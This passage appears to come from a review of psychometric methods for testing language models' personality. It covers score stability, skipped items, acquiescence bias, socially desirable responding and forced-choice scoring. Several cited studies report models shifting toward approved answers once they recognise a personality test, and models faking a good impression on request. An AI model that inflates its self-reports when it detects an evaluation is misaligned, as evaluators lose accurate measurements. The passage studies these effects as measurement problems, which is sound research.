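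Treating a model as one respondent avoids this mistake, but it only works if the model's scores are stable over time. Bodroža and colleagues tested this by giving seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, in June 2024. No model received an update between sessions. For each trait, they calculated an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the items that got high answers the first time get them again, and close to 0 when the two sets of answers are unrelated.

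Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement on 17 of 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16, GPT-4 on six and Gemini on five. Agreement was better on the BFI-2 than on the HEXACO-100, and only three of the seven models reached at least fair agreement on honesty-humility. Bodroža and her co-authors suggest that HEXACO items describe particular everyday experiences, such as cleaning one's office or home, so a model has to make up its answers. Among the scales with at least fair agreement, they found high conscientiousness in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and high honesty-humility in GPT-4o and Llama 3.

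These correlations compare answers item by item, so they don't measure whether a percentile is stable. On BFI-2 conscientiousness, GPT-4 scored 3.67 in both sessions, which is at the 62nd percentile of the norms, yet its intraclass correlation was zero. The percentile stayed the same even though the model rated different items high and low in each session. GPT-3's correlation on honesty-humility was also zero, but this is less concerning. Its score averaged 4.91 over the two sessions, and when almost every answer is a 5, there is hardly any pattern among the items to repeat.

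GPT-4's emotionality score, however, changed between sessions. Its mean of 2.53 and standard deviation of 1.10 over the two sessions imply scores of about 1.75 and 3.31, which are at the 1st and 62nd percentiles of the online respondents. A single session would not have revealed this change, and two sessions per model are too few to tell whether such a jump is rare.

Shao and colleagues collected more runs from their nine newer models:

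- Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite
- DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi K2

Each model completed seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, five times in English and five times in Chinese. Each item was a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Scores can also shift with the number of items in a prompt. Most models gave similar answers across runs, with the two GPT models among the most consistent and Kimi K2 the least. The intraclass correlations used to measure this consistency may be somewhat too high because they include only the items that a model answered in all five runs.

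A statistical classifier trained on four of the runs identified which of the nine models had produced the answers in the fifth about 82 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Its best accuracy was 78 percent when it was trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones, and 73 percent in the other direction. This is good evidence for treating a model as one respondent with its own consistent way of answering.

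However, those habits produced different scores in the two languages. In Chinese, the models scored higher on average in extraversion and lower in agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. GPT-5.4's scores changed least between languages, while those of both Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 changed more. Some scores also changed with a second prompt that had nearly the same wording, but Shao's team used it two months after the first, so changes to the models may have contributed.

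For the human comparison, Shao and colleagues averaged both languages and all five runs into one score per model. They then compared it with the human mean and the range containing the middle 95 percent of people. The models' scores generally varied less than people's. A score inside the 95 percent range could fall anywhere from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. The average also hides differences between a model's Chinese and English answers, and a user who writes only in Chinese sees only the Chinese ones.

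A percentile is easier to interpret if it is reported with the model version, the prompt, the language and the spread across runs. A researcher who tests GPT-5.4 in English under one prompt has a result for that combination only. To make a claim about GPT-5.4 in general, the researcher would need to show that the percentile stays roughly the same under other reasonable prompts.

### Blank answers

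Across Shao and colleagues' seven questionnaires, 13.32 percent of answers were still missing after the fifth attempt. Models declined to answer more often than this figure shows, because the software kept the first valid answer. An item that a model declined four times and answered on the fifth attempt counts as answered.

The blanks were not random. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left 1.94 percent of items unanswered, and DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81 percent. All nine models skipped more items in English than in Chinese (17.16 versus 9.48 percent overall). On the Big Five questionnaire, extraversion had nearly as many blanks (25 percent) as emotional stability. The pattern was consistent enough that a classifier could identify a model from its blanks alone with 67 to 78 percent accuracy.

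Averaging only the answered items, as Shao and colleagues did, is the same as assuming that the missing items would have averaged the same as the rest. To see how much that can matter, take the 12-item BFI-2 conscientiousness scale with Soto and John's norms. Suppose a model leaves three items blank and the other nine average 4.67 after recoding:

| Treatment of the three blanks | Score | Percentile |
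|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4.67 | 95 |
| All scored 5 | 4.75 | 96 |
| All scored 3 | 4.25 | 86 |
| All scored 1 | 3.75 | 66 |

Leaving out the blanks gives the model almost the highest rank available. This is fair only if the model skips items at random, and it may well skip the ones about tidying a room or doing chores and answer the ones about careful work. Its score would then describe only the part of conscientiousness that suits an assistant, while the people in the norm sample answered both kinds of item.

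Skipped items can also make a model's personality appear to change with the language. Across the seven questionnaires, Kimi K2 skipped 34 percent of items in English and only 6 percent in Chinese, so its scores in the two languages come partly from different items. This could explain some of the apparent change in its personality.

Researchers can correct much of this because the Open-Psychometrics file contains every person's answer to every item. They can drop the items that a model skipped, rescore all 603,322 people on the remaining items, and rank the model among the new scores. The rank would then refer to a shorter scale that covers less of the trait, but the model and the people would be scored on the same questions.

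## When a model agrees whatever the item says

A trait score assumes that the respondent's answers depend on the content of the items. A model that answered "agree strongly" to everything would describe itself as both talkative and quiet, yet the usual scoring would still produce five trait scores and five percentiles.

Directional response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. Acquiescence is a bias toward agreement. *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports* (Soto, John and colleagues, 2008) uses "acquiescence" for both directions, but the narrower sense is more useful for language models because some of them lean toward disagreement. What looks like acquiescence in a model may instead be a preference for high numbers or for whichever option comes last, since all three habits give the same answers on the usual 1-to-5 form.

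### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer with one equation:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θ is the respondent's trait level. The keying sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is the number of answer steps by which the respondent's answers shift toward agreement, and it is negative if they shift toward disagreement. The noise is specific to each item and mostly averages out over many items.

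Let F be the mean answer to the forward-keyed items, and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before recoding. Putting k = +1 and k = −1 into the equation gives

F = θ + b

R = 6 − θ + b

A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, whereas a higher bias raises both. Subtracting one equation from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = 3 + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − 3

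Suppose a model averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 4.0 and its bias is 0.5. For a respondent who always answers 5, the trait estimate is 3 and the bias is 2. The formula returns the midpoint of 3 whenever the answers ignore the keying, so a 3 can mean that the answers contain no information about the trait rather than that the respondent has a moderate level of it.

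### What the bias does to a scale score

Ordinary scoring subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, which turns their mean into θ − b. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, then

score = (1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + b(1 − 2p)

If acquiescence raises a model's answer to every item by b, and a proportion p of the items are reverse-keyed, it adds b(1 − 2p) to the mean item score. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, p is 0 and the score rises by the full b. On a balanced scale, p is 0.5 and the bias cancels out. If most items are reverse-keyed, acquiescence lowers the score.

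All five scales of the 44-item BFI have more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items, according to the scoring key in John (2008). The table applies that key to two respondents who never read the items. Their percentiles are based on the same human means and standard deviations as GPT-5's percentiles.

| Trait | Reverse-keyed items | Score for always 5 | Percentile | Score for always 1 | Percentile |
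|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2 of 10 | 4.20 | 63 | 1.80 | below 1 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 of 9 | 3.22 | 33 | 2.78 | 15 |
| Extraversion | 3 of 8 | 3.50 | 64 | 2.50 | 22 |
| Agreeableness | 4 of 9 | 3.22 | 27 | 2.78 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 3 of 8 | 3.50 | 70 | 2.50 | 27 |

Someone who agrees with every item scores as rather disagreeable, not very conscientious and more neurotic than most people. GPT-5's profile is nearly the reverse, so acquiescence alone can't have produced it.

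Bias would raise the score more on a scale with no reverse-keyed items. If a scale had the same human spread as the BFI's (0.72) but only forward-keyed items, a respondent with average agreeableness and a bias of 0.5 would rank at about the 76th percentile. On the actual BFI scale, the same bias adds only 0.06 to the score, which puts the respondent at the 53rd percentile.

The formula also limits how much acquiescence could have raised GPT-5's ranks, even without its answers to individual items. The highest possible forward-keyed mean is 5. If GPT-5 had answered 5 to all five forward-keyed agreeableness items, the four reverse-keyed ones would have to average 3.36 after recoding to give the 4.27 that Sakai and colleagues report. Its bias would then be 0.82 and its trait estimate 4.18, which would put it at the 76th percentile instead of the 80th. In the same worst case, conscientiousness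 would fall from the 94th percentile to the 93rd. Openness has only two reverse-keyed items, so its rank could fall much further, from the 86th percentile to the 64th. These figures assume that the people in the norm sample have no bias on average.

On a balanced scale, a strong bias toward agreeing can lower a high score, because 5 is the highest possible answer. A respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of 1 would average 5.5 on the forward-keyed items without that limit, but can only reach 5. The recoded reverse-keyed items average 3.5, so the score is 4.25. On the BFI agreeableness norms, the drop from 4.5 to 4.25 moves the respondent from the 88th percentile to the 79th.

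### How much people and older models agree

People differ in acquiescence too, though not by much. To measure it in 230,047 volunteers aged 10 to 20, Soto and colleagues picked 16 pairs of BFI items with opposite meanings, such as "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet", and averaged each person's 32 raw answers. The variance of these averages was 0.14 among ten-year-olds and 0.07 among twenty-year-olds, and it was virtually the same in a comparable sample of thirty-year-olds as among the twenty-year-olds. A variance of 0.07 means a standard deviation of about 0.26 of an answer step.

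These figures leave out the most extreme cases, because Soto and colleagues dropped people who gave the same answer over and over (0.9 percent of the 17- to 20-year-olds). A model that answered this way would usually stay in a study and receive a percentile.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They gave each model the 50 IPIP markers and compared its answers with those in the million-person file that Caron and Srivastava used. Their "agree bias" is the mean of the forward-keyed answers minus the mean of the reverse-keyed answers after recoding. In the notation above, that is (θ + b) − (θ − b), or 2b. Because they pooled all 50 items, the difference is exactly 2b only if every trait has the same share of reverse-keyed items. Otherwise, a model's trait levels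 could also affect it.

People's agree bias averaged close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were about 1.5, so b is 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89 percent of people, which is high but not statistically significant. Fewer than 1 person in 200 would have a bias as high as the other two models. The BFI data give similar results. With human values of b centered on zero and a standard deviation of 0.26, b = 0.3 is at about the 87th percentile and b = 0.75 is above the 99th.

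A bias of 0.75 makes a model's percentile depend heavily on which items the researcher uses. If the model's trait estimate for agreeableness equals the human mean on the BFI, its forward-keyed items alone would put it at the 85th percentile and its reverse-keyed items alone at the 15th. With GPT-4's smaller bias, these would be the 66th and 34th percentiles.

Sühr and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have caused the bias. People rated all three models' replies during training, and raters may prefer replies that agree with them. This explanation is plausible for three models that all lean toward agreement, but results from a larger group complicate it.

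### Differences among 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models, all trained as assistants. Forty-six were open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). The other ten were proprietary, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. They presented each item in a new conversation, at temperature zero. The human comparison group was 20,993 people from Johnson's archive.

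They checked whether respondents with a high forward-keyed mean F also had a high reverse-keyed mean R. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the correlation between F and R is negative, because people who agree that they worry tend to deny that they stay calm. If respondents differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive.

| Trait | Correlation among 56 models | Correlation among 20,993 people |
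|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

The signs are opposite on every trait. A model that agreed more than others with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with items about staying calm.

Meyer and colleagues convert each correlation into a bias share, the part of the variation between respondents that comes from bias. If trait and bias are independent, F and R each have a variance of σ²(θ) + σ²(b), and their covariance is σ²(b) − σ²(θ). Writing r for the correlation between them,

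bias share = σ²(b) / (σ²(θ) + σ²(b)) = (1 + r)/2

The bias share was 81 to 90 percent among models and 9 to 16 percent among people.

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Leaving these models out lowers the correlations to between .55 and .74, which still implies bias shares of about 78 to 87 percent. Language models often misread negations, which could make them agree with reverse-keyed items by mistake. But the correlations hardly changed when the researchers used only reverse-keyed items without a negation.

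Some models were biased toward agreement and others toward disagreement. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy, a learned habit of agreeing with the user, which should bias every model toward agreement. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out assistant training as a cause. Different companies' training could bias their models in different directions, and the panel had no base models for comparison.

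Larger open models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, and was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. The typical size of their bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. But part of any one person's apparent bias is noise, and when Meyer and colleagues removed that noise by comparing the models with the average of all people, the proprietary models were more biased than people on every trait. Their forward-reverse correlations were weaker than the open models' but still well outside the human range. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten models.

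### What a large bias share implies for a percentile

According to the study's abstract, models' apparent profiles are artifacts of the instrument and not properties of the models. The evidence for this is strong when models are compared with each other, especially small open ones. It is much weaker when the question is why GPT-5 or GPT-4 ranks high among people, because a bias share describes differences between models and doesn't measure how far their average is from the human average.

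For example, suppose three models all have an agreeableness of 4.2 and differ only in bias, at −0.4, 0 and +0.4. Their forward-keyed means are 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6, and their reverse-keyed means are 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2. The correlation between the two sets of means is +1, and the bias share is 100 percent. On a balanced scale, though, the bias cancels out, so all three models score 4.2, which is at the 77th percentile of the BFI norms, and acquiescence does not affect their rank.

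A bias share can also be large because the models' trait levels are similar. The human spreads of 0.72 in BFI agreeableness and 0.26 in acquiescence give a bias share of about 12 percent, in line with what Meyer and colleagues found for people. If models had the same spread of bias but a trait spread of only 0.12, their bias share would be 83 percent. Some narrowing of trait levels is likely, because companies train assistants toward similar ideals. It doesn't fully explain the bias shares in this panel, because the open models' biases were also larger than people's in absolute terms.

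The panel also differs from the three imaginary models in that its trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, instead of near 4 on agreeableness. On the BFI norms, an agreeableness score of 3.0 is at only the 18th percentile. But answers that ignore the keying also produce an estimate of 3, so these estimates may be poor evidence of the models' agreeableness. If they do reflect it, the familiar high-agreeableness profile may be less common among small open models than among the well-known assistants.

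To interpret an individual percentile, a reader needs the model's own bias and the share of reverse-keyed items. That share is between 40 and 60 percent on all five IPIP-NEO-300 scales, so even a bias of 1 would change a trait score by at most 0.2. The same bias would change the score more on a narrower scale made up mainly of forward-keyed items.

### High reliability without a trait

Researchers sometimes defend a model's scores by pointing to Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well the items of a scale hang together. For a scale of n items with an average correlation of r̄ between them (after recoding),

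alpha = n × r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) × r̄)

Ten items with an average correlation of .61 have an alpha of .94, which most psychologists would call excellent. But the items may correlate only because some models agree with everything more than others do.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 questionnaires and decision tasks about risk-taking, for a total of 29 instruments with different shares of reverse-keyed items. A task item is reverse-keyed when its risky choice has the other label, so that a model can't look risk-seeking merely by always choosing B. Among models, the average correlation between items was .61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and close to zero on balanced ones. Across the 29 instruments, this average had a correlation of −.95 with the share of reverse-keyed items. Among people, this correlation was −.41, and their answers remained consistent on balanced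 instruments.

The response model explains the pattern. After recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ²(θ) + σ²(b), where θ is the trait and b is the tendency to agree. Two items with opposite keying have a covariance of σ²(θ) − σ²(b). All pairs on a forward-only scale have the same keying, but a balanced ten-item scale has 20 such pairs and 25 with opposite keying. If models barely differ in the trait, the average covariance on a balanced scale is slightly negative, which makes alpha negative too. Alpha fell to −.52 on one of the risk tasks.

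A model's answers can be systematic even when alpha across models is low. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within one inventory. A low alpha is also compatible with all the models sharing a trait level, since alpha depends on differences between respondents.

### Yes-or-no questions

Braun (2025) looked for the bias outside personality testing in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, classified passages from legal documents in English, German and Polish. Each question came in five wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, "don't you agree" that it was, and whether the model disagreed that it was.

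In English, rewording the neutral question as a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option ("Void" in this example) by 31 to 203 percent. Braun concluded that the models are biased toward "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The conclusion is doubtful for the "disagree" questions. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means saying the clause is valid, so the natural baseline is the number of "Valid" answers to the neutral question. Braun's percentages use the number of "Void" answers instead. All five models answered "no" less often than they answered "Valid" to the neutral question.

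The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a forward-reverse pair, so the method of adding the two halves works here as well. A model that answered consistently would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, and "yes" would make up 50 percent of its answers. Braun's counts give these percentages:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 48 | 64 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60 | 43 | 58 |
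| Gemma 2 27B | 64 | 58 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 67 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 50 | 66 |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes" in English, and GPT-4o leans neither way. Some of the extra "yes" answers may be mistakes, since a model that misread "disagree" as "agree" would also give the same answer to both questions. The English data don't establish a general bias toward "no".

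*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases toward "yes" in some models and toward "no" in others, including current reasoning models. This fits the two-sided bias in Meyer and colleagues' panel better than it fits a single tendency shared by all language models. But logic problems and legal classifications have correct answers, and a model may respond to them differently than when it is asked to rate its own character.

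### Balanced keying as a remedy

The simplest remedy is a questionnaire with balanced scales, such as the BFI-2. In research on people, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2020), in *True or False?*, found that correlations with outside criteria were almost twice as large for scales of reverse-keyed items as for scales of forward-keyed ones. Correcting for acquiescence made the correlations more similar. They recommend balanced scales built from pairs of opposite items.

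For an unbalanced scale, researchers can report the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means separately so that readers can estimate the bias and remove it. Suppose a model averages 4.8 on the eight forward-keyed openness items of the BFI and 2.2 on the two reverse-keyed ones. Its ordinary score is 4.6, at the 83rd percentile. Its bias is 0.5 and its trait estimate is 4.3, at the 69th percentile. Ideally, researchers would correct the human scores in the same way before looking up the percentile. The estimate is rough because, with only two reverse-keyed items, a single odd answer can change it considerably.

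John's scoring instructions include a correction based on the 16 opposite pairs. It subtracts a respondent's average over the 32 items from every answer, then divides by the standard deviation of those 32 answers. The subtraction removes a general tendency to agree or disagree, and the division removes differences in how readily people use the ends of the scale. If a model gives almost the same answer throughout, the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it greatly magnifies small differences. If every answer is identical, the standard deviation is zero and the correction can't be calculated.

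Many questionnaires don't allow this correction. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, used a balanced index to compare models' acquiescence with people's, but only two of its instruments had both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. For cases like this, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, which is easier than rewriting them. Nobody has tested whether this works. Meyer and colleagues did try reversing the scale on every item, and the items were still consistent with one another only on instruments with few reverse-keyed items.

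Balanced keying has drawbacks in human research, where people sometimes misread reversed items and the scales become slightly less consistent. It also removes only the tendency to agree or disagree regardless of what the item says. A respondent who strongly agrees with "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone" and strongly disagrees with "Is sometimes rude to others" gets an estimated bias of zero and the highest possible trait estimate, even if both answers are self-flattery.

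## When a model gives the approved answer

A model can also score high through socially desirable responding, which means prioritizing a good impression over accuracy. Psychologists sometimes define the term more loosely. Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019), in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, quote a textbook definition that covers any tendency to choose answers reflecting "socially approved behaviors", whether or not the answers are true. An assistant that accurately describes itself as patient and helpful could fit the loose definition but not the strict one.

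### Why balanced scales don't remove it

Meyer and colleagues' equation for an answer contains the trait level θ, the keying sign k and the agreement bias b. Socially desirable responding needs one more term. Let d be the number of answer steps by which a respondent shifts toward the approved answer. On a scale whose high end people admire, such as agreeableness, the approved answer is "agree" on forward-keyed items and "disagree" on reverse-keyed ones. The shift therefore changes sign with the keying, exactly as the trait does:

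answer = 3 + k(θ − 3) + kd + b + noise

The forward-keyed mean F and the reverse-keyed mean R (before recoding) become

F = θ + d + b

R = 6 − θ − d + b

and the estimate that removes acquiescence gives

3 + (F − R)/2 = θ + d

The agreement bias mostly cancels out of the score, but d, the shift toward approved answers, stays in it in full. On the BFI norms, a d of 0.5 moves a respondent of average agreeableness to the 76th percentile, while an agreement bias of the same size moves them to the 53rd.

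A model's rank rises only to the extent that its d exceeds the norm sample's. Because θ and d always appear as a sum, no scoring rule can separate them without outside information, such as how the respondent answers when nobody seems to be judging.

### Impression management and self-deception

In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided the habit of giving approved answers into impression management and self-deception. Impression management is favorable self-presentation to suit the situation. MHS, which publishes one of Paulhus's tests, describes self-deception on its *PDS™ French Edition* page as a tendency to give "honest but inflated self-descriptions". Paulhus found that the two were separate factors in commonly used desirability scales. Students who answered publicly scored higher than those who answered anonymously, most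 of all on the impression management scales. He recommended controlling for impression management in personality tests, but not for self-deception.

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports early results for OpenAI's GPT on Paulhus's inventory. Compared with the human average, GPT scored high on impression management and low on self-deception. It also took an overclaiming test, which catches people who claim to know nonexistent words, such as "choraline". GPT made no false claims in the first two sessions, and the test was dropped from the study.

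The high impression management score is hard to interpret because such scales rely on people having ordinary faults. The Marlowe-Crowne scale, an older test of the same kind, has 33 true-or-false statements about behavior that is either admirable but rare or frowned on but common. Few people can honestly say, for example, that they have never intensely disliked anyone, so a person who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating. But a language model's denial that it ever sneaked into a movie without paying is accurate, so it isn't evidence of exaggeration.

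Researchers can't easily tell whether a model "believes" a flattering answer, but they can check whether its answers change with the situation, as Paulhus did with his students.

### One item or twenty at a time

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how easily a model could identify the questions as a personality test. They split a 100-item IPIP Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items, started a new session for each batch, and repeated each condition 30 times. A batch of 20 items is easier to recognize as a questionnaire than a single item.

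The table shows results for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. To illustrate the size of the shift, the last column gives the percentile that a person at the human median would reach after an equal shift. It is not GPT-4's own rank.

| Trait | 1 item | 20 items | Shift in human SDs | Median person moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 | 92nd |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 | 92nd |
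| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 | 81st |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 | 88th |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 | 13th |

All five scores moved in the direction people admire, by 1.2 standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th.

For other models, Salecha and colleagues compared 1 item with 10 and found shifts of 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Within each company's range, the newer or larger model shifted more. These models are now several generations old, so the figures can't be applied to current ones.

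The researchers checked whether the models recognized the test by showing them five random items and asking where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, PaLM 2 55 percent and GPT-3.5 45 percent. Salecha and colleagues suggest that models that recognize the survey more often also shift more, but the link is loose. Claude 3 recognized the survey twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet the smaller Claude 3 model, Haiku, shifted less than GPT-3.5 did (0.29 against 0.48).

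A more direct test was to tell GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Even with a single item in the prompt, this moved its answers toward the desirable end about as much as including five items without mentioning the survey.

The researchers also checked for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. When they reworded every item to be forward-keyed, the shift was 1.15 standard deviations, about the same as with the ordinary questionnaire. When they used negations to make every item reverse-keyed, the shift fell to 0.54, which would still move a median person to the 71st percentile. If acquiescence explained the difference, the ordinary questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have produced a shift between the two. It didn't, so the awkward negated wording may be part of the reason for the smaller shift. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling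 them and changing the temperature made little difference.

### Which answers are the candid ones?

All five of GPT-4's one-item scores lie between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the neutral point. A model given "Make friends easily" with no context may choose the middle option because it has no basis for any other, so these scores may not be its honest answers. The 20-item scores might then show a model that has begun to describe a character, and flattery need not explain the whole shift.

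O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found evidence on both sides of this question. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini each answered four health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", seeing the items either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 comparisons, seeing the items together made the score more socially desirable. For example, GPT-4o's mean score on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell from 13.5 to 7.3.

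Real adults average about 3 on that questionnaire. The isolated answers described someone with moderate depression or worse, and even the "desirable" answers described someone more depressed than average. The isolated score is a poor estimate of a typical member of the public, and much of it could come from choosing middle options.

That explanation doesn't fit the alcohol questionnaire. With isolated items, the two GPT-4o models scored near the bottom of the scale and the two o1 models much higher. Showing the items together lowered the o1 models' scores but raised GPT-4o mini's from 2.5 to 5.2, which is the undesirable direction. O'Malley considers desirability the simplest explanation overall, partly because Salecha and colleagues produced a shift by naming the survey in a one-item prompt, which added hardly any text. But naming the survey also indicates that the item asks for a self-description,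 so it could discourage neutral answers for reasons unrelated to desirability. As a better control, O'Malley proposes placing the items among neutral filler so that the prompt length stays the same.

Percentiles from studies that show items one at a time, as Shao and colleagues did, are not comparable with percentiles from studies that show items in groups, whatever the cause of the difference. The models Shao and colleagues tested still scored high on conscientiousness and emotional stability, so a model can score high without seeing a long list of items.

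### How much people raise their scores

Job applicants have a reason to choose approved answers. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combines 20 studies that tested the same people both as applicants and when little was at stake. People described themselves more favorably as applicants.

In *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (2023), Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues estimated the size of such shifts across many studies. Faking raised scores on rating scales by 0.75 standard deviations on average, and by 0.99 on traits that suited the situation. Those increases would move an average person to the 77th and 84th percentiles of honest respondents, respectively.

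GPT-5's agreeableness on the BFI was 0.85 standard deviations above the mean of online volunteers, so someone of average agreeableness could rank about as high by faking. Its conscientiousness was 1.56 standard deviations above the mean, which is more than faking usually adds to a person's score. If everyone in the norm sample had raised their scores by 0.75 standard deviations, with the same spread, GPT-5 would drop from the 80th percentile to the 54th on agreeableness and from the 94th to the 79th on conscientiousness. GPT-5's rank therefore depends on how candid the volunteers were, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 was faking.

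Faking is less of a problem for employers than this suggests. According to *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), a review, faking lowers the validity of personality tests, but the scores still predict something useful. An employer compares applicants who all have the same motive to fake, whereas researchers who rank a model among volunteers can't rely on a shared motive.

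### Models told to make a good impression

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) adapted a standard faking experiment for nine models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five levels, with phrases such as "very" or "a bit" to set the strength of each trait. Each model answered as each persona twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give a really good impression.

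For each model and trait, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across personas:

d_z = mean change / standard deviation of the changes

The sign for neuroticism was reversed, so a positive value always means a more desirable score. On rating scales, all 45 effects (nine models times five traits) were positive and significant.

A large d_z doesn't necessarily mean a large change in rank. If every persona's score rose by 0.2 of a human standard deviation, give or take 0.1, d_z would be 2, but a median person whose score rose by 0.2 would only reach the 58th percentile. Okada and colleagues describe the effects as similar in size to those Speer and colleagues found in people, and warn that the human figures combine many tests and scoring methods.

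The experiment shows that models can identify the approved answer and give it on request. It doesn't measure how far a model's ordinary score is inflated. People can also fake when asked, but that doesn't show that they fake on every questionnaire. A model that follows instructions well should show a large effect even if it normally answers honestly. The models were also playing assigned characters in both conditions, so neither set of answers is a model's usual self-description.

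### Choosing between equally desirable statements

A forced-choice questionnaire makes flattery harder by asking respondents to compare statements instead of rating each one. Okada and colleagues used a graded version with 30 pairs. Respondents choose a number from 1, meaning that the left statement is much more accurate, to 7, meaning that the right one is. Each pair combines two traits and two statements of nearly equal desirability:

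- "Respect others" (agreeableness) and "Remain calm under pressure" (low neuroticism)
- "Get chores done right away" (conscientiousness) and "Make friends easily" (extraversion)
- "Get back at others" (low agreeableness) and "Shirk my duties" (low conscientiousness)

To match the statements, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each one from 1 to 9. In a check on 100 adjectives, both models' ratings correlated at .95 with people's. A computer search then paired statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points.

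The ratings may also help explain why GPT-5 scored about average on BFI extraversion but high on conscientiousness. "Complete tasks successfully" was rated 9.00, "Am the life of the party" only 6.47, and "Don't talk a lot" 4.98, which is almost neutral. A respondent looking for approval therefore has less to gain by claiming to be outgoing than by claiming to be conscientious. This explanation doesn't fit all the results, since "Cheer people up" was rated 8.68 and instructions to impress did raise the models' extraversion.

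Only 4 of the 45 faking effects remained significant with the matched pairs. Forced choice also reduces faking in people, but by less. Speer and colleagues found that faking raised scores by an average of 0.41 standard deviations on forced-choice tests, compared with 0.75 on rating scales. The human tests did not always match the statements for desirability.

#### Why simple forced-choice scores have no percentile

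The obvious way to score a forced-choice test is to give a point to the trait of whichever statement the respondent picks. If all the statements are forward-keyed, a test with 30 pairs and five traits gives everyone exactly 30 points, or six per trait on average. Someone high in all five traits and someone low in all five could both score six on each, since neither has a trait that stands out. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a respondent's traits are strongest, but a percentile has to compare respondents with each other.

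Okada and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate trait levels from the probability of each answer. In their version, each statement has a utility u = aθ, where θ is the respondent's level on its trait and a is how strongly the statement reflects that trait (negative for reverse-keyed statements). The answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

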